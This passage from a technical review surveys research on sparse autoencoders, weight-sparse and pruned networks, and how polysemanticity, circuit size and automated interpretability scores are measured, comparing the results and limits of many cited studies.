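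The result means that making a code sparser improves interpretability only up to a point, and then reduces it. It doesn't support dense codes, because even at an L0 of 200 only 0.6 per cent of the latents are active. There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, most latents in one Gemma layer had projections even closer to zero than at 200, while a separate group had large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent learns its own threshold for firing, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

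### The same sparsity with different latents

The right L0 isn't enough if the features overlap heavily. The 50 features in the test above fit into 100 dimensions without overlapping, but Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave four types of autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. The features occurred independently, so correlations could not cause mixing.

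When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The BatchTopK autoencoder recovered three out of 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, although all three explained about two thirds of the variance in the data. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Since the autoencoders had the same average sparsity, sparsity can't be sufficient for finding the true features.

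The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as they are in language. All four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Recovering a small share of the features can still cover most of their occurrences. In this test, the most common 8 per cent of features make up about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent make up nearly 99 per cent. The missing features matter more if the user is looking for something rare.

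The true features of a real language model are unknown, but one can train two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights and compare their latents. If the data determined a single sparse code, as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem, and training found it, the latents would be the same. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most latents differed. They matched latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights, much the same criterion as Jedryszek and Crook used. In TopK autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of latents were shared. With 32,768 latents on the smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had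 no counterpart in the other eight.

Latents without a counterpart in the second autoencoder can still have a clear meaning. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with 87 per cent accuracy, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. But shared latents scored higher on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

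The way an autoencoder enforces sparsity also matters. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK autoencoders, which cap the number of active latents, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose point out that the TopK function is discontinuous, since a tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another. They suggest this may give training more places to get stuck. The result favours L1 over TopK, but it doesn't compare L1 with L2.

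Latents can be repeatable across seeds and still be wrong. In the TopK autoencoders, overlap between seeds fell as the number of active latents (L0) rose, so the sparser codes were more repeatable. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that codes mix features when L0 is too low. These findings are compatible because correlations in the data push every seed toward the same mixtures.

### Latents that fire often

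Both an L1 penalty and a cap on active latents discourage latents from firing often, yet most autoencoders learn some that do. Some researchers treat these dense latents as a training defect and add penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense latents reflect something the language model computes. They define a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

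To find out where dense latents come from, they trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The dense signals therefore come from the language model's activations, not the autoencoder.

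Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two to represent a quantity that takes both signs. If that quantity is rarely zero, at least one of the pair will be active on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues identified what several groups of dense latents track:

- Some follow the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. This is relevant to nearly every prediction, for instance because a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence grows longer.
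- In early layers, some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in".
- In the last layer, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a given letter. There were 21 dense latents of this kind, a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer.
- One pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing its direction made the model's predictions less uncertain, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze a later normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to regulate its confidence.

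A latent that encodes distance from the start of a sentence has a single meaning even if it is active half the time, so a latent can be interpretable without being sparse.

Some pairs of dense latents in the middle layers are harder to classify because they track different topics in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues amplified one latent of a pair, the model's continuation shifted toward the topic that the latent had tracked in that text. A language model acting as judge found the continuations unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it had examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. These latents affect the output predictably, but no fixed concept describes them. They may mark "the current topic",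 although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

They have explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. Even the dense latents that aren't such sums may not match the model's own variables, because sparsity does little to single out a set of axes when latents are often active together.

### What an automated score can miss

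Most evidence about what latents mean comes from automated scores, which have limits. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads up to 15 of the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of the model then uses the description to classify 100 other texts, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share it classifies correctly.

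This score measures whether a description predicts when the latent fires, not whether the latent has one meaning. A latent that responds to apostrophes and to Korean text could get a perfect score if the description mentions both. The score is also unlikely to detect absorption. Suppose a latent for animals fails to fire on elephants, and elephants appear in one text out of 10,000. The chance that any of the 50 random texts mentions elephants is about 0.5 per cent, so the description "animals" would almost always look accurate.

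In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. As a control, they also ran the trained models with every token's usual input vector replaced by a fresh random one, so a repeated token got a different vector each time. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model use the latents' descriptions to judge which tokens in a text activated them.

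Across model sizes and layers, latents from the trained and randomised models scored similarly, and both were far from the control. In the largest model, the trained version's scores even dropped in the later layers.

The likely reason is that text already has sparse structure before a model processes it, since each position holds one word out of tens of thousands. If an input is a sum of sparse features, **x** = *D***z**, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *WD***z**, a sum of the same features along different directions. An autoencoder can find them just as well. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks might make the structure sparser, and leave open which effect matters more.

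A second measurement did separate the models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token *t* (the base of the logarithm only sets the unit). A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models it stayed low.

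In a random network, a latent that fires on only one word is sparse and has one meaning, so its high interpretability score is correct in that respect. However, the score is not evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. The random-network test therefore counts against the usual interpretation of the scores, but not against the claim that sparse latents are easy to describe.

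### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In a looser version, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the latents' thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

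| Test | Fully trained | Decoder close to random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability score (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | — | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | — | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

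The causal editing test swaps latent values between inputs, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It measures whether the swap changes the country the model assigns to Paris without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The autoencoder with a nearly random decoder did as well as the fully trained one.

These baselines are only partly random, because fixing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent fires. The interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, so a latent can do well on both whatever its decoder direction is. The looser version also gives the decoder room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. This is a close match compared with two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which typically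 have a cosine of about 0.02.

The random encoder is the stricter test of whether sparsity produces interpretable latents, because only it randomises the activation patterns. With 160 of 73,728 latents active, the average latent fires on about one token in 460. About 30 per cent of these random latents scored above 0.7, so firing rarely is enough to make some latents describable. But most of the trained autoencoder's interpretability comes from what its encoder has learned.

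The probing result also weakens the case for an L0 of about 200 in Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso based that case on a peak in sparse probing performance, but at a similar L0 a random decoder scored as well as a trained one. The two studies used different sets of tasks, so their results don't conflict, but good probing performance is weak evidence that the decoder directions match true features. Korznikov and colleagues add that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such. They think a new type of autoencoder that clearly beat the random baselines would be better evidence of real features.

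### Comparing measures of polysemanticity

Mencattini and colleagues tried to test the measures themselves. Their trade-off theorem implies that allowing more active latents or a larger reconstruction error never raises the lowest attainable polysemanticity. They turn this into a condition for any good measure. If one autoencoder has no more active latents and no larger an error than another, and has strictly less of at least one, the measure should rate it as at least as polysemantic as the other.

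They define *V* as the fraction of such pairs that a measure ranks the wrong way round, so a perfect measure has a *V* of 0 and a random one has 0.5. A second number, ρ, is a rank correlation over all the autoencoders together and should be close to 1. They applied both to nine measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests, using existing TopK and ReLU autoencoders for Gemma. The results for the TopK autoencoders included the following.

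| Measure | *V* (should be 0) | ρ (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability score | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge by changing latents) | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 |

Three others, including the absorption score, were close to chance. On the ReLU autoencoders, every measure except feature splitting went in the wrong direction. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no common measure clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that the automated interpretability score, the most expensive of them, does worst.

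The condition is less compelling than it looks, because the theorem covers only optimal autoencoders and the test uses ones that may not be optimal. If a fully trained autoencoder is both more accurate and more monosemantic than one with the same L0 that stopped training early, a measure that ranks the two correctly counts as making a mistake. Such pairs may be common. Within one family of autoencoders, a lower L0 usually means a larger error, so when one autoencoder has both a lower L0 and a smaller error than another, the two often differ in something else, such as dictionary size.

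A *V* of 0.89 means that the sparser and more accurate autoencoder usually got the higher automated interpretability score. Mencattini and colleagues interpret this as a fault in the score. It could also mean that sparser, more accurate autoencoders really are more interpretable, or that the score rewards the same properties as the training loss. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations. They acknowledge that it checks consistency and doesn't measure interpretability directly, and they suggest building benchmarks from data in which the experimenter controls the concepts.

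### Words with two meanings

A measure can also go wrong because of the inputs researchers use to test a unit. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* examined 407 words with several meanings in nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared the activity of neurons on pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, such as the two senses of "bank", and on pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In every model, the shared word produced more overlap than the shared meaning. Among input pairs that would make a neuron look polysemantic, about 57 per cent contained the same word. (This applies only to test inputs with ambiguous words.)

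Autoencoders showed the same pattern. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both meanings. On GPT-2, the proportion was nearly the same with a dictionary four times as large.

These latents are not all polysemantic. A latent for nouns should respond equally to both kinds of bank, and so should a latent for the word "bank" itself. In one of the paper's examples, a latent in a GPT-2 autoencoder has the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it fires on 47.5 per cent of inputs and responds equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". The label is clearly wrong. The paper concludes that the latent encodes word form, but a latent that fires on so many unrelated words can hardly identify any of them. It might instead be a dense latent of the kind that Sun and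 colleagues describe, with a function unrelated to the words.

The size of the error depends on the measure. When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score for shared word forms, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons that had looked polysemantic no longer did. They call this estimate conservative, but it suggests that most of the neurons did not look polysemantic merely because of ambiguous words.

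### Interpretability and steering

If a latent corresponds to something the model uses, amplifying it should change the model's output in the expected way. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They then compared the autoencoders' interpretability scores with how well they steered the models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders also steered better about 65 per cent of the time.

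The weak link between interpretability and steering may arise because many latents describe the input without much affecting the output. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by about 53 per cent over the best earlier output-based selection method. Among the selected latents, however, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero and was sometimes negative. A latent's effect on the output is therefore a better guide for controlling a model than how easy the latent is to describe.

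## Networks trained or pruned to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder describes a language model without changing it. Researchers can also make the model itself sparse by holding most of its weights at zero during training, removing weights afterwards, or limiting how many neurons are active on each input. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI explains that sparse activations make each feature fire only occasionally, while sparse weights leave most features unconnected to each other. Neither kind of sparsity guarantees the other. For example, a feature that fires rarely can still have thousands of connections.

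The strongest evidence that sparsity helps interpretability is about connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of nonzero weights instead of adding an L1 penalty. They measured how many connections it takes to explain a behaviour, not how many features each neuron carries.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. After every optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

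A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that was kept. An L1 penalty would also produce zeros, but it would shrink the remaining weights, and the number of zeros would depend on the strength of the penalty and on the data. Gao and colleagues combined the limit on nonzero weights with an L2 penalty, in the form of ordinary weight decay, so their study doesn't compare L1 with L2.

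It also does not isolate the effect of sparse weights, because the models kept only a quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size.

The limit on nonzero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many. The residual stream in an ordinary transformer has no privileged basis.

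### Counting the connections in a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. They then trained the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node left on, and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

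Among models with equal training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of circuits in the dense models, measured by the number of edges (nonzero weights between a circuit's nodes). Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact made performance on the task collapse, so the model needs those nodes.

Counting edges favours sparse models. If 20 nodes in one layer feed 20 nodes in the next, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a model with one nonzero weight in 100 would have about four if the nodes were chosen at random. A sparse model could therefore have fewer edges but just as many parts to understand. Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead, in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits.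 On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. So the advantage isn't just a result of counting edges, but it varies with the task.

### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with a double one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

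- In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

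The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that, because there are so few connections, one might be able to find such a circuit without starting from a task.

They also examined the circuit's nodes on ordinary training text. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they had hand-picked it, and not all the nodes had such a clear pattern. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Sparse connections can therefore shorten an explanation even when some nodes remain polysemantic.

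A second circuit gives better evidence that the explanations are right. To decide whether one or two closing brackets are needed, the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, the six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to work out, and the researchers had chosen tasks whose circuits looked simple.

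### The cost in capability

If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the language model worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both circuit size and performance. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros speed them up little. The researchers don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

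Gao and colleagues therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

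### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori's main criticism is that the search for circuits rewards any set of nodes that solves the task, so it can assemble a mechanism that the complete model doesn't use. To test this, he searched for circuits that output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a task with no basis in language. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10.

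Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to men's names in the complete model but to women's names in the circuit. In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the complete model completed 81 per cent of those sentences correctly.

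Part of the problem is a normalisation step that rescales the activations. When the search removes most nodes, this step amplifies the weak signal that remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Preventing the extra amplification led to much larger circuits.

These results don't directly refute Gao and colleagues. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages would have given circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun, but he concedes that they might have been more faithful. He blames the search method, and says his results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. But they do mean that a small circuit is weak evidence by itself, and that predictions such as the one about long lists are stronger evidence.

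### Explaining single weights

A different test avoids searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each nonzero weight matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short condition describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then restored the weight only where the condition held and computed

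$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{condition}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}},$$

where *L* is the model's loss. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the full model, 2.010 without the weight and 2.001 with the weight restored where the condition holds. The recovery is then 0.9. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the condition recovers at least 0.75 of the loss, its opposite recovers at most 0.25, and the condition holds in no more than half of all places.

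The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, passing required a reliably high average score on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the condition | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

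Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data, but the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights. For every 100 nonzero weights in the sparse model, about 10 pass and 90 remain unexplained. The dense model has 5,000 for each of those 100, and about 75 of them pass while more than 4,900 don't. Much of the benefit of sparsity is therefore that there are fewer weights to explain.

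The test also works better on weights with large individual effects, since noise hides small ones. Dense models have few such weights because they spread their work over many, so their low scores partly reflect how little each weight matters. The conditions mostly concern a word and its neighbours and can't express, for example, "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

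One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and the method found a separate condition for each, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Sparse weights thus make it possible to break a neuron's response into parts, whether or not the neuron has a single meaning.

### Removing weights after training

Removing weights from a trained network, known as pruning, takes much less compute than training a sparse one. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes individual units easier to interpret. They applied magnitude pruning to ResNet-50, an image classifier, removing the fifth of the remaining weights that were smallest in absolute value each round. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, which gave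 it a chance to learn new features.

A unit counted as interpretable if the image regions where it fired strongly overlapped with regions that people had labelled as, for example, a colour, an object or a scene, and the overlap was more than 5 per cent of the two regions combined. In three networks, the number of interpretable units among the last 2,048 stayed about the same until pruning left only 16.8 per cent of the weights. With further pruning, it fell along with accuracy.

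The criterion is lenient. If a unit fires on 100 pixels and a labelled object also covers 100, an overlap of 10 pixels is enough to meet it. The criterion also doesn't depend on how many other concepts the unit responds to, so pruning could have changed polysemanticity without affecting the result.

In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher measured polysemanticity directly in toy networks with known features, as the average number of features that affect each neuron. Plettscher removed whole neurons and retrained the networks, expecting the remaining neurons to take on more features. The results were inconclusive, and in some cases polysemanticity fell.

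The most thorough recent test used vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from such a model, then trained it further to recover accuracy. Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same extra training, because further training alone can change neurons.

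| | Original | Extra training only | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of nodes | 15.0% | Slightly larger than original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| How well neurons separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Spread of neurons' responses over classes (entropy) | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |

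Modularity here means how much more cleanly the weights split into groups than the same weights do after shuffling. It rose steeply, but the neurons didn't become more selective than those in the original model. An entropy of 3.23 corresponds to an even response to about 25 classes, and 3.80 to about 45. The neurons in the 70 per cent model separated classes slightly better than those in the copy that had only extra training, but the reverse was true in a second vision transformer.

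The circuits in this study are the nodes needed to decide whether an image belongs to a particular class. Zhang limited the amplification that Drori had identified and compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well. The pruned circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original circuits, roughly as expected from removing 70 and 90 per cent of the weights throughout the model. They had slightly more nodes than the original circuits, which averaged about 11,000, too many to read one by one.

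Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. This would explain why circuits shrank in Gao and colleagues' study but not in Zhang's. The two studies also differ in data, tasks and architecture, so testing the explanation would require training a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

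### Selective neurons and accuracy

If networks needed selective neurons to perform well, we might expect better training to produce them without a special penalty. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need such neurons by adding a term to the loss that directly raised or lowered class selectivity. Class selectivity is how much a neuron's response differs between classes. Because the term acted on the neurons' responses, it was not an ordinary L1 or L2 penalty.

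Reducing selectivity in ResNet18 improved its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, by over 2 per cent. In ResNet20, trained on the CIFAR10 image set, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy significantly in every model and dataset tested.

A neuron can have one meaning without being selective for one class. A neuron that detects wheels, for example, is monosemantic but responds to cars, buses and bicycles. The experiment therefore doesn't show that monosemantic neurons hurt performance, but it does show that good accuracy is no reason to expect selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos also warn against treating single units as representative of how a network works.

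More recent work gives single neurons a larger role, at least in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of ordinary dense models give as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. This weakens the case for using 100 times as much compute to train a sparse model. But Arora and colleagues counted neurons, while the gain from sparse weights lies mainly in the connections between them. A neuron that helps control one behaviour can also take part in others.

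### Sparse activations inside language models

Some language models limit the number of active neurons during training, much as a TopK autoencoder limits its active latents. Because the limit applies to individual neurons, they are a natural basis to inspect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model of this type whose neurons are "highly monosemantic", with an automated interpretability score of 0.866. *TopK Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that neurons specialise more in particular concepts.

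These results suggest that sparse activations can make neurons clearer, even though L1 left features sharing neurons in some toy models. However, a neuron with two meanings can still get a high automated score, as an autoencoder latent can. Both models also use a hard limit, which, unlike an L1 penalty, doesn't shrink the activations that survive.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies an L1 penalty to a language model's activations to save time and memory. At the recommended strength, more than 30 per cent of the neurons in the feedforward layers were dead, meaning that they never fired during a training step of about a million tokens, but this had no obvious effect on the model's performance. Stronger penalties produced more dead neurons.

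A neuron could be dead because the winner-take-all mechanism left it without a feature, or because it contributed too little to outweigh its penalty, so the number of dead neurons doesn't show how many features the others carry.

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) counted specialised neurons in networks trained with an L1 penalty on activations, using two sets of simple synthetic images. L1 left 479 specialised neurons on the first set, compared with 1,188 under a TopK limit, and 86 out of 8,192 on the second, compared with 328. Dead neurons explain only part of the difference. On the first set, 41.7 per cent of neurons were dead under L1 and 34.4 per cent under TopK, so even among live neurons the specialised share was less than half as large under L1. The comparison uses one random seed, and the L1 networks were sparser, so a weaker penalty might have left more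 specialised neurons.

No known study puts an L1 penalty on a language model's activations and also measures how interpretable its neurons become, so whether such a penalty leaves fewer polysemantic neurons than weight decay is untested in language models. A fair test would have to report dead neurons separately, because losing the weakest neurons can by itself raise the average interpretability score, as it can with autoencoder latents.
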